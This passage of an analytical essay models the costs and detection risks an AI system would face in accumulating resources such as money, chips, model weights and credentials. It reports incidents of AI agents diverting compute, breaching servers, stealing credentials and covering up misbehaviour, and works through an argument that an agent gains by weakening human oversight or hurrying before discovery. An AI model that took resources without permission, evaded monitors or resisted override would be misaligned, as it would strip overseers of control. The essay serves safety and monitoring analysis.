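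Thorstad also questions what can be inferred about a real system from rearranging its rewards. An agent may avoid shutdown under most rearrangements, but developers do not assign rewards by shuffling them, and the agent acts on the values it has. This weakens the inference from the theorem to trained systems, though training could still produce harmful values for other reasons.

### Random desires

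Gallow examines what would follow if a superintelligent agent's desires were completely random. He represents desires by giving each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. Whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each action over the other, so the thesis has to be about how likely an agent is to choose each one.

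He finds only three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. To illustrate the bias towards having more choices later, suppose one action allows three different plans and another allows only one. If all four plans are equally predictable and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent has a three in four chance of taking the first action.

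An agent with random desires also has no general aversion to costs. It is as likely to prefer a world in which it wastes electricity on idle servers as one in which it saves that electricity. Holding costs would then matter only by changing which outcomes the agent can reach.

In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that control over the future is very valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that there is a bias toward gaining power, because more plans begin that way, and a bias against it, because those plans leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

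Gallow thinks the natural objection is to the choice of probabilities over desires. Under most goals that developers would give a system, similar outcomes have similar value. A system that values curing 1,000 patients would presumably value curing 1,001 slightly more, and more money or computing power would probably help it cure more. For goals like these, the case for acquiring resources is stronger than for random desires.

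Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about a system's goals. They suggest assuming more about its environment instead. Desires for power or self-preservation would be more likely to lead to catastrophe if people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems, took the products of their work and frustrated their goals. But hostile conditions also raise the risk of loss, which, as described earlier, can lead a holder to keep either more or less.

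*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a cost to an AI system. It avoids the problem of random desires by deriving the direction of its main result from premises about persistence, but leaves the size of the effect as an open question.

### Adding a positive holding cost

The claim that resources would be useful to have still stands at any holding cost, as long as the agent can discard what it does not want. But the weakest of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems fails at any positive holding cost, because it shows only that taking a "cheap lunch" is no worse than leaving it, and even a tiny cost can make leaving it better.

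Their stronger theorems still hold if the benefit is large enough. Suppose an agent can achieve a utility of 50 elsewhere without a region's resources and 60 with them, and could lose at most 4 in the region. By the same proof, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if the total cost of holding them is less than 6. At higher costs, the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Turner and colleagues' result needs a similar condition, because a cost that falls only on the side with more options can make most goals favour the other side. The bias towards more choices that Gallow describes could be reversed in the same way if the agent dislikes the cost. Near-absolute power could justify a much larger holding cost because it would help with almost any goal. If anything less is of little use, the benefit of such power resembles the threshold benefits described earlier.

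Holding costs matter most for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit because it depends on how much an agent would accumulate. If disempowering humanity took 1,000 units of resources, an agent whose benefit from holding x units is 10 ln x would have reason to hold that many only if each unit cost 0.01 or less to keep.

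## Upkeep and decay of resources an AI system could hold

Real holding costs vary a great deal between resources, and some depend on what the holder does with the resource in the meantime.

### Money

The US Federal Reserve held its benchmark interest rate at 3.75% to 4% in October 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*). If large, safe deposits pay about 4%, someone who keeps $1 million in banknotes gives up about $40,000 a year in interest.

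The interest forgone by holding cash already includes the loss from inflation. EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) puts inflation at 3.7% over the year to September. At that rate, cash loses about 3.6% of its purchasing power in a year, while a deposit earning 4% gains about 0.3%. The gap between them is roughly the interest forgone. Prices rose by 22% over five years, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, so a banknote held throughout lost 18% of its purchasing power.

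### Running AI chips

Chips need electricity, a building with cooling, and repairs. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that a large data centre contains $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt of server power. Hardware worth $1 million therefore draws about 33 kilowatts at full power. In a separate cost breakdown, Epoch AI assumes 71% average utilisation and a 14% overhead for cooling and other losses, which brings the average draw to 27 kilowatts. The U.S. Energy Information Administration puts the average industrial price of electricity for August 2026 at 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the electricity costs about $23,000 a year, or 2.3% of the hardware's price. At the commercial price of 14.47 cents, it would be 3.4%.

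The building costs more than the electricity. Epoch AI puts land, construction, cooling and electrical equipment at $14 billion per gigawatt, or about $470,000 for every $1 million of hardware. Assuming a 20-year life and 4% interest, this comes to about $42,000 in the first year.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. At that rate, about 6% of chips would develop a fault in a year, or 9% with memory faults included. Many of these faults probably didn't destroy the chip, since the run needed significant manual intervention only three times. If the owner had to replace 6% of the chips each year, and chips made up two thirds of the hardware's price, replacements would cost about 4% of the hardware's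 price per year.

Electricity, space and failures together come to roughly 10% a year. An owner who unplugs the chips and stores them avoids nearly all of this, but the chips still lose value as better ones arrive.

### The dispute over how fast chips lose value

Companies spread the price of a server over its assumed useful life, but they disagree about how long that is. In 2025 Meta lengthened it to five and a half years for certain servers, while Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some of its own, citing faster technological change, particularly in AI. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that such lives were far too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* also assumes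 a working life of three years, but offers little evidence for the figure. Hardware bought for $1 million loses $182,000 a year over five and a half years and $333,000 a year over three.

The best evidence that chips lose value quickly is how fast new ones improve. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, or 45% before adjusting. If old chips had to match new ones on price per calculation, they would lose about 31% of their value each year. By late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as its older H100. An H100 would have had to sell for about $11,200 to compete, but Epoch AI puts its 2025 price at $26,000.

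Some evidence suggests that AI chips lose value slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a new H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, about 7% a year. These are prices for new chips, so they could miss a larger fall in the value of used ones. But Michael Intrator, who runs the cloud company CoreWeave, said in November 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, another customer rented them at about 95% of the original rate.

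Both sets of figures come from a shortage, when many buyers couldn't get as many new chips as they wanted and so had reason to keep paying for old ones. If supply caught up, the H100's price could fall quickly towards the level at which its performance per dollar matches that of newer chips. Performance per dollar also improves unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation took over. An owner's chips could therefore lose little value for several years and then a lot at once.

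Part of the disagreement is about what a useful life means. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network. It rents for $2.50 an hour, a plausible rate for an H100, and customers use it 80% of the time. Electricity and space then cost about 37 cents per rented hour. If the rent falls by 31% a year, it stays above 37 cents for about five years, so the chip is worth running for about as long as the companies assume. But more than 60% of its rental income over those five years arrives in the first two, and its resale value should fall early as well. A chip can therefore lose value quickly and still have a long working life, and straight-line depreciation would understate the early loss.

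The calculations below use a loss of 20% a year, which corresponds to a five-year life, and treat 7% and 31% as the extremes. This may count some failures twice, since an accounting life can already allow for them.

### Rented computing

Someone who rents chips doesn't bear their depreciation, but pays for as long as the rental lasts. At $2.50 an hour, renting a chip for a year costs $21,900, more than half its purchase price. Keeping rented chips in reserve is therefore very expensive, though the cost stops when the customer gives them up. At 20% depreciation, owning and running a chip costs about $13,800 a year, so owning is cheaper for anyone who needs the chip for more than about 5,500 hours, or 63% of the year.

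A customer who gives up cloud capacity may not get it back. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports a statement by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that customers making large commitments had taken most of AWS's cloud capacity through 2027 and part of 2028. Amazon kept some back for customers who rent without a commitment, but users reported trouble getting even ordinary machines. This scarcity acts like a higher replenishment cost in the inventory models and gives customers a reason to keep capacity they don't currently need.

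### Copies of model weights

A trained model is stored as its weights, the numbers set during training. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which cost about $200 a year to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Running the model costs far more, because the weights alone would need the memory of 11 H100 GPUs, which cost about $240,000 a year to rent at $2.50 an hour each. An AI system could therefore store a thousand copies of such a model for less than the cost of running one.

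A model's weights lose value as newer models appear. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and late 2025. Among the models with the best combination of price and performance, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The fall was about 31-fold for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software engineering data were too sparse to rule out no progress.

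The owner of old weights benefits from some of this progress, since cheaper chips also reduce the cost of running old models. To isolate the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. The remaining improvement was threefold a year. Some of that may come from better software that also speeds up old models. If none of it does, and a model costs $240,000 a year to run, an equally capable new model will cost $80,000 a year to run one year later.

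The old weights are then worth nothing as a tool if the rival's weights are free, which can happen within months. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The abilities of a stolen leading model would therefore not stay exclusive for long, but the copy could still do everything it did on the first day, and that may be all its holder needs. An AI system that wanted to preserve its own goals might also keep its own weights however outdated they became, and its holding cost would be little more than the $200.

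### Accounts and access rights

Passwords, software keys and certificates cost almost nothing to store, but many stop working after a fixed time or when somebody revokes them. A web certificate, for example, lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an industry body of certificate issuers and browser makers, adopted rules that cut a certificate's maximum life from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *SSL/TLS Certificate*, 2025).

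An agent that obtains one certificate a day and renews none can never have more than 200 valid certificates under the 2026 limit, or more than 47 from 2029. Renewal removes this ceiling but takes more work as lifetimes shorten. Keeping 100 sites certified took at least 92 renewals a year under the old limit and will take about 780 under the 2029 limit. Software can handle these renewals cheaply for whoever controls the sites. But the rules will also require fresh proof of control, because issuers will eventually be allowed to reuse an earlier check for only 10 days instead of 398. Even someone willing to pay more will therefore lose a site's certificate soon after losing control of the site.

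Other access has no fixed end date. If each account's owner has a 10% chance of changing the password each month, an intruder who collects passwords can expect 28% of them to still work after a year. Using a password probably raises that chance, because the owner may notice the activity.

### A million dollars for a year

The table compares three ways of holding $1 million for a year, using the figures above and leaving out staff and taxes. The idle chips are unplugged and kept in a storeroom that costs almost nothing.

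| | Idle chips | Chips rented out | Deposit at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest forgone | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss of value at 20% | $200,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| Failures | 0 | $40,000 | 0 |
| Electricity | 0 | $23,000 | 0 |
| Building and cooling | 0 | $42,000 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | $438,000 | $40,000 |
| Net holding cost | $240,000 | −$93,000 | 0 |

Idle chips have a large net holding cost. The deposit has none, since the interest it earns equals the interest forgone. Renting out the chips more than covers their holding costs, leaving the owner $93,000 better off than with the deposit.

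The result for idle chips is robust. Holding them costs $110,000 even if they lose only 7% of their value, and $350,000 if they lose 31%. The result for chips that are rented out is less certain, because it depends on both the rent and the loss of value.

| Loss of value in a year | Net holding cost of idle chips | Net holding cost of chips rented out | Rent at which renting out breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
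| 7% | $110,000 | −$223,000 | $1.23 an hour |
| 20% | $240,000 | −$93,000 | $1.97 an hour |
| 31% | $350,000 | $17,000 | $2.60 an hour |

Cloud capacity is scarce, so an owner would probably find customers now. If the shortage ended, rents and resale values would probably fall together, so an owner could move from the top row to the bottom one and also earn less per hour.

An AI system that uses its chips for its own work is in much the same position as one that rents them out, provided the work is worth at least the market rent. A stockpile of idle chips, however, is expensive to hold.

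### Moving into cheaper forms

These differences suggest that upkeep may not limit accumulation, because an agent can avoid the cost of idle chips by holding money and buying chips when it needs them. Upkeep would then change the form of its resources much more than the total. For example, if an agent spends $1 million a year on chips that lose 20% of their value a year, it can never own more than about $5 million worth, because a stock cannot exceed its inflow divided by its decay rate. If it deposited the same amount each year instead, its balance would have no such ceiling.

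An agent can also get more computing for its money by waiting. If the performance a dollar buys keeps rising by 45% a year, $1 million left on deposit at 4% for three years will buy about 3.4 times as much as $1 million spent today. An agent that needs no computing until then has a strong reason to hold money, and the cost of holding money gives it almost no reason to hold less. Money also helps an agent whose resources are useless below a threshold, because the agent can save in deposits until it can afford enough of them, and so avoid nearly all of the holding costs in the meantime.

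However, the agent can't compute with money. It has to convert the money into computing capacity first, and for large amounts this is slow. Among the data centres that Epoch AI tracked, reaching one gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. Parts can take as long as buildings, and TechRadar's *First RAM, now circuit boards* reported in November 2026 that some orders for circuit boards were taking up to 30 months. Renting is quicker when capacity is available, but much of Amazon's capacity is already taken for the next year. A buyer who wants a large amount at once may also push up the price.

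The delay matters most when the need is unexpected. An agent that knows it will need a data centre in three years can order one in time and keep most of its wealth in deposits until the bills arrive. If the need could come at any moment, the agent has to weigh the delay against the cost of a reserve. At the rates in the table, keeping $1 million of idle chips costs $240,000 a year. If the chance of an urgent need is 10% a year, the reserve is worth keeping only if waiting would cost more than $2.4 million.

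Even this reserve need not sit idle. The agent could rent out its chips on short contracts and take them back when it needs them, so that the rent covers the reserve's cost. It would still have to wait for the current contracts to end, and short contracts may bring in less because the chips sit unused between customers.

Identity checks are another obstacle to converting money. Banks and cloud companies generally want to know who their customers are, and an AI system has no legal identity of its own. It would probably need a person or company to hold the deposits and sign the contracts, and they might refuse to help or might keep the money. It could hold cryptocurrency without such help, but many cryptocurrencies pay no interest and fluctuate widely in price. These problems may make money, nominally the cheapest form of wealth to hold, more costly for an AI system acting without permission.

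The objection is right about total wealth, at least for an agent with secure access to interest-bearing deposits, because upkeep hardly limits how much such an agent can hold. Upkeep does limit how much idle computing capacity the agent keeps ready. How much that restrains the agent depends on how often it would need a large amount of computing sooner than it could buy it.

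## Detection risk and AI accumulation

Money and model weights cost so little to keep that upkeep hardly limits how much of either an AI system could hold. But someone may notice resources that the system wasn't given, take them back and perhaps shut the system down. Whether this risk works as a holding cost depends on when it arises.

### Risk when taking and risk while keeping

Suppose a stock of x units is again worth 10 ln x per period, and the system would lose 20,000 if discovered. If all the risk comes when the system takes units, and each unit adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of discovery, each unit carries a one-time expected loss of 2. A system that plans to keep its stock for 100 periods should keep taking units until the value of one more over that time, 100 × 10/x, falls to 2, which happens at 500 units.

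If each unit instead adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk of detection in every period the system holds it, the expected cost is 0.2 per unit per period, and the best stock is 50 units however long the system plans to keep it.

| Periods the system plans to hold the stock | Best stock if the risk comes only when taking | Best stock if the risk continues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 500 | 50 |
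| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 |

(These figures simply add up the risks, and leave out interest and the gains that discovery would cut short.)

A one-off risk of detection therefore hardly restrains a patient system. Once the system has the stock, the risk has passed and gives it no reason to return anything. If one stolen password opens a whole account, the risk may not even depend on how much the system takes.

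The risk that someone will discover old evidence is not a holding cost, even though it continues over time. A log of the theft may survive for years and be discovered at any time. But the system would not lower that risk by giving up half its stock, because the log would still exist.

### Which resources keep leaving traces

Chips in use leave the most traces. They draw power, give off heat and are unavailable for their owner's other work. At the earlier rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, 10 diverted chips cost their owner $600 a day and 1,000 cost $60,000, so a larger diversion is harder to overlook. Rented chips also appear on a regular bill.

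Logging in to an account, paying for something or renewing access leaves a record, but an unused password leaves none. Banks also keep records of deposits. Copying a large model's weights causes one burst of network traffic, and storing the copy then adds almost nothing to a bill. Running the model uses power and incurs rent again.

Most of these traces come from using a resource rather than having it. Electricity, cooling and repair costs also come mostly from use, so detection risk and upkeep both fall mainly on active computing. Neither does much to limit a hoard of dormant files and passwords, but such a hoard is of little use until the system runs something.

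### Human override as a cost

People may also stop or redirect an AI system that has taken nothing. *The Veto Variable*, by Aaron Kingsley Clark, treats this possibility as a cost to an agent with any goal, provided several assumptions hold. The goal must take time to achieve, so that the agent fails if somebody shuts it down or changes the goal too early. The goal must not itself require that people exist and do well. The agent must also regard the goal as settled, by which Clark means that it sees no value in an override, either as information about the goal or as a way to catch its own mistakes.

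Suppose such an agent would achieve 100 on average if nobody intervened, and an override reduces that by 60 on average. If the chance of an override is 10%, the agent can expect 94, and if the chance falls to 5%, it can expect 97. Clark concludes that the agent would do better if people were less likely to override it, as long as their ability to intervene, the harm an override does and the resources they supply stay the same. The agent therefore has an incentive to weaken oversight.

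The agent may still find that accepting oversight is its best choice. Clark compares this with three alternatives: becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them. The average gain from an attempt is

qΔ − c − p(d′ − d),

where q is the chance of success, Δ is what success recovers, c is the cost of trying, and p is the chance of provoking an override. The expected loss is d if the agent accepts oversight and d′ if it provokes an override.

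In the example, d is 6. Suppose an attempt costs 0.5 and has a 50% chance of recovering 3, while a provoked override would cost 80. If the attempt has a 10% chance of provoking an override, the agent loses 6.4 on average by trying. If the chance is 1%, it gains about 0.3 on average. The chance of detection can therefore determine whether weakening oversight is worthwhile, even though the direction of the incentive is the same in both cases.

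In the example, the expected loss from an override is 6 whether the agent holds 10 units or 1,000, so it doesn't make the next unit less worthwhile and isn't a holding cost. The risk of an override becomes a holding cost if a larger stock makes people more likely to intervene, or if they seize the stock when they do. If they seize it, the chance of an override becomes part of each unit's risk of loss, h.

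The incentive can also reverse. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used their off-switch game to show that an agent unsure of its goal may want people to keep the power to stop it, because it can learn about the goal from their decision. This requires the agent to be realistic about its uncertainty and people to choose reasonably well. An agent certain of its goal may also want oversight if it expects people to catch its errors.

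*The Veto Variable* concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". An agent's expected loss from being overridden could be above zero but negligible. If the agent behaves well, people rarely have reason to intervene, so it would gain little by spending resources to stop them.

Clark also gave the premises to eight leading AI models and asked what followed. Six derived both the cost and the incentive in most of their answers. This suggests current models can work out the argument, but it doesn't show whether they would act on it.

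### What AI agents have taken

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe several AI agents that used resources without permission. One was ROME, an agent trained for software tasks by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during training, ROME used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, though none of its tasks called for this. The mining took computing power away from the training and raised its cost.

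Alibaba Cloud's firewall exposed the mining by flagging suspicious network traffic. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's own actions. The violations recurred over several runs. The account doesn't give the number of chips or the total time, so it can't show whether a larger diversion would have been detected sooner.

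OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a longer case. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a shared software server on 12 May 2026, and reached the internet without permission on 26 May. In July, during tests of their hacking skills, agents used other people's credentials and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also pooled the computing power of separate test runs and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the runs after a security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

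An OpenAI team had already seen some of the messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Greater use made the agents more conspicuous, as one would expect of a continuing risk, but for weeks they faced few consequences. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

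The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which the company's Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In four of these runs, the models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 machines ran in the hour or so before the package registry's security systems removed it. The same model had tried and failed to get money for a phone number.

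The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it began its review in late July. The two organisations it could reach at first had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. A Claude model that was allowed to use the internet took unauthorised actions there during one of the institute's tests.

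METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people's knowledge.

The incidents offer little evidence that detection risk deters AI agents. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and those that refused to join in gave ethical reasons or said it wasn't part of their task. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so most of the time they thought the real systems were part of the exercise and had no reason to fear detection. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

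Detection can limit a stock even if it deters no one. When OpenAI rebuilt its server and revoked the agents' credentials, the agents lost both, whether or not they had considered that risk. If people find and remove 5% of an unauthorised stock each period, the removals cap its size in the same way as decay. It is hard to tell how high that cap is in practice, because the only public cases are ones that somebody noticed.

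### Permission, safety and haste

An AI system may also obtain resources lawfully, for example by doing paid work through an account that its owner has authorised. Detection risk doesn't limit accumulation that people have approved, because there is no breach to detect. The owner can still take the money back, but may never want to.

Approval usually has a limit, though, and detection risk begins above it. Suppose a system gets a benefit of 10 ln x from holding x units, and its holding cost per unit is 0.1 per period with permission and 0.3 without. If it has permission for 20 units, it has reason to take about 13 more, because another unit is worth more than 0.3 until the stock reaches about 33. If it has permission for 40, another unit adds only 0.25, so it has no reason to exceed its allowance. A larger allowance can therefore remove the reason to take resources without permission, although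 the system ends up with more in total.

A large stock might also protect its holder. *The Veto Variable* gives the example of an organisation that is "too big to fail". If people depend on what an AI system does with its resources, they may hesitate to shut it down even after they discover a breach, so having more resources would reduce its risk of being shut down.

However, the system first has to get through a stage in which its holdings are large enough to notice but too small to protect it. If this stage lasts 50 periods and the chance of discovery is 2% in each, the system has a 36% chance of getting through undetected. If the chance of discovery is 0.2% per period, that rises to 90%. Early monitoring therefore matters most when larger holdings could later protect the system.

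An agent that expects to lose its resources soon may use them at once, just as an oil owner who fears seizure pumps faster. Closer monitoring could therefore lead it to take a harmful action sooner. This matters more if the agent already has enough resources for its plan, because the prospect of discovery then gives it a reason to hurry. If the plan needs 500 units and it has only 50, acting early means failing or attempting something smaller, which also warns people of the danger.

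Clark argues that punishing a failed attempt, however harshly, does little to deter an agent that is confident of success, so lowering its chance of succeeding matters more. Better security on the systems the agent would need can do this, and unlike the threat of discovery, it doesn't give the agent a reason to hurry.

### Monitoring as a way to set the holding cost

People choose how closely to watch AI systems, so detection risk is partly a policy choice, unlike a fixed holding cost such as the decay of grain. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires such monitoring whenever models at or above a certain capability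 level use tools in training or tests.

An AI that triggers an alert loses resources only if somebody acts on the alert. If monitoring tools flag 90% of unauthorised use but staff dismiss half of the alerts, the chance of an effective response is 45%. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

This rule has a serious drawback if false alarms are common. Anthropic's review found about one real case in every 23,500 runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false alarms along with the six real cases.

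Regulators can give developers more reason to accept such costs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission could open investigations of the two companies over their incidents as early as December 2026, and could fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. Because the developer would pay the fine, the fine would raise an AI system's holding cost only if it led the developer to monitor more closely or respond faster.

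Developers do not fully control the risk of detection either, since a more capable system may be better at avoiding it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and called on developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. In the example of continuing risk, a system that halved its chance of discovery would have reason to hold 100 units instead of 50, unless better monitoring restored the original risk.

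## How language models manage stock when holding is costly

The calculations so far assume that an AI system weighs holding costs correctly. Researchers have tested this assumption on a small scale by giving language models an inventory problem with stated costs and comparing their orders with the optimal ones.

### Fifteen rounds of the newsvendor problem

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller LLaMA-8B play the newsvendor problem. In each of 15 rounds, the model ordered stock to sell at 12 francs a unit, then learned the demand and its profit. Unsold units lost all their value at the end of each round. A unit cost 3 francs in the high-margin game and 9 in the low-margin one. In the main version, the researchers told the models that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. They repeated each condition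 ten times.

The critical ratio is 3/4 at the high margin and 1/4 at the low one, so the best orders are 225 and 75. The table compares these orders with the average orders of the models and of people in an experiment from 2000. The last column shows the expected profit from always placing the average low-margin order.

| | Order at a unit cost of 3 | Order at a unit cost of 9 | Expected profit per round at a cost of 9 |
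|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 225 | 75 | 114 |
| People | 177 | 134 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −85 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −60 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −24 |

Tripling the cost of an unsold unit lowers the most profitable order by 150 units. People cut their orders by 43 units, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by only 7 each, and LLaMA-8B increased its order. At the high margin, where unsold units cost less, GPT-4's average order would earn only 4% less than the best one. At the low margin, any order above about 150 units loses money on average, and all three models ordered more than that.

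The models did better with some other patterns of demand. When demand had a long tail on the high side, the best orders were 165 and 135, and GPT-4o came within 4 units of both. But these orders are close to the average demand of about 150, so a model that starts from the average has to adjust less.

Liu and colleagues think the models started from average demand and adjusted too little, a habit the models may have learned from human writing. The models' explanations often mentioned "balance". In one low-margin round, GPT-4o ordered 230 units, three times the optimum, after high demand. GPT-4 sometimes worked out the best order and then changed it to reduce risk, even in a version of the task where every order was sure to make a profit. Liu and colleagues call this overthinking and attribute it to the model's architecture rather than to a lack of knowledge.

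The evidence for that explanation is weak. In the version with guaranteed profits, the prompt also contained the formula for the best order. Demand ran from 901 to 1,200, a range as wide as before, but GPT-4's average error at the low margin fell from 100 units to 5. GPT-4o was within about 1 unit of the optimum at both margins. Most of the original error therefore seems to come from failing to apply the formula without a reminder. Liu and colleagues also examined only the models' orders and written explanations, not their internal workings.

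### Stock that carries over

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on five tasks. The first was a newsvendor game of 20 rounds. In the second, the model had to replenish a single stock when both demand and delivery times were random. The third was the beer game, in which four firms in a supply chain each order from the next one up. The last two tasks involved larger networks, where a warehouse or seller could choose between a slower and a faster source of supply.

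Zhao and colleagues framed the newsvendor problem in two ways, asking models either to maximize profit or to minimize the shortfall from the profit that perfect foresight would have earned. The best order is the same in both cases. People often switch from avoiding risks to taking them when a choice is about losses, but the models did not.

Zhao and colleagues scored each model's anchoring on average demand, with 0 for ordering the best quantity and 1 for ordering the average. With a high margin, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, GPT-4.1 scored about 0.4, Qwen 2.5 72B about 0.7, and GPT-4o close to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 1.4, which means it ordered on the opposite side of the average from the best order.

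The replenishment task had a holding cost for each unit left over at the end of a period and a penalty for each unit owed to a customer.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Periods out of stock | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

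Qwen held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1, but it ran out just as often and its costs were twice as high. Its orders were also further from the best orders in hindsight (a distance of 608, against 467 for GPT-4.1). GPT-4o held a large stock and still ran out in almost half the periods, so it must often have ordered at the wrong time. DeepSeek-V3 had the smallest stock and the most stockouts. The models therefore had no common tendency to hold too much.

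Prompting Qwen to reason more slowly and reflectively lowered its anchoring score from about 0.7 to 0.25. In the beer game, orders usually swing more widely the further a firm is from the final customer. Letting Qwen see information about its partners cut one measure of this amplification from 13.8 to 4.5. Given the same information, GPT-4o copied its partners, and its orders then hardly varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best on the newsvendor task but had the widest swings in the beer game.

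### Changing the holding cost

Testing whether a model responds to a holding cost by the right amount requires varying the cost and seeing how the stock changes. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,320 inventory problems, some based on real clothing sales. Each unit left at the end of a period incurred a stated fee, which ranged from a nineteenth of the profit on a sale to the full profit. The table shows how often stock was left over when Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose the orders, when a standard ordering rule did, and when the two were combined.

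| Who chose the order | Fee equal to the profit on a sale | A quarter of the profit | A nineteenth of the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Rule, with the model's estimates | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Model, shown the rule's order | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

If deliveries were immediate and demand followed a predictable pattern, the best percentages would be 50, 80 and 95. Delivery delays make these unattainable, so the fair comparison is between Gemini and the rule. Gemini's percentage moved in the right direction but by less than 3 points, while the rule's moved by almost 13. Even when keeping a unit for one period cost as much as selling it would earn, Gemini had stock left over in three quarters of the periods.

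Gemini nevertheless made more profit than the rule overall, earning 49% of a theoretical maximum against the rule's 45%. Its advantage came from problems in which a quarter of the orders never arrived, because it could work out that a delivery was missing and the rule could not. When demand followed a stable pattern and deliveries were reliable, Gemini earned 65% and the rule 80%. A model can therefore make a good profit while responding very weakly to holding costs. The best overall result, 54%, came from letting Gemini see the rule's recommendation and decide whether to follow it.

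In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), pairing a language model with a mathematical solver lowered costs by 27% when deliveries were quick and 34% when they were slow. Holding costs were 68% higher in the problems with the largest savings than in the problems with the smallest. One would expect this if a model working alone barely adjusts to holding costs, though shortage penalties were also 58% higher in those high-savings problems.

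### What newer models do

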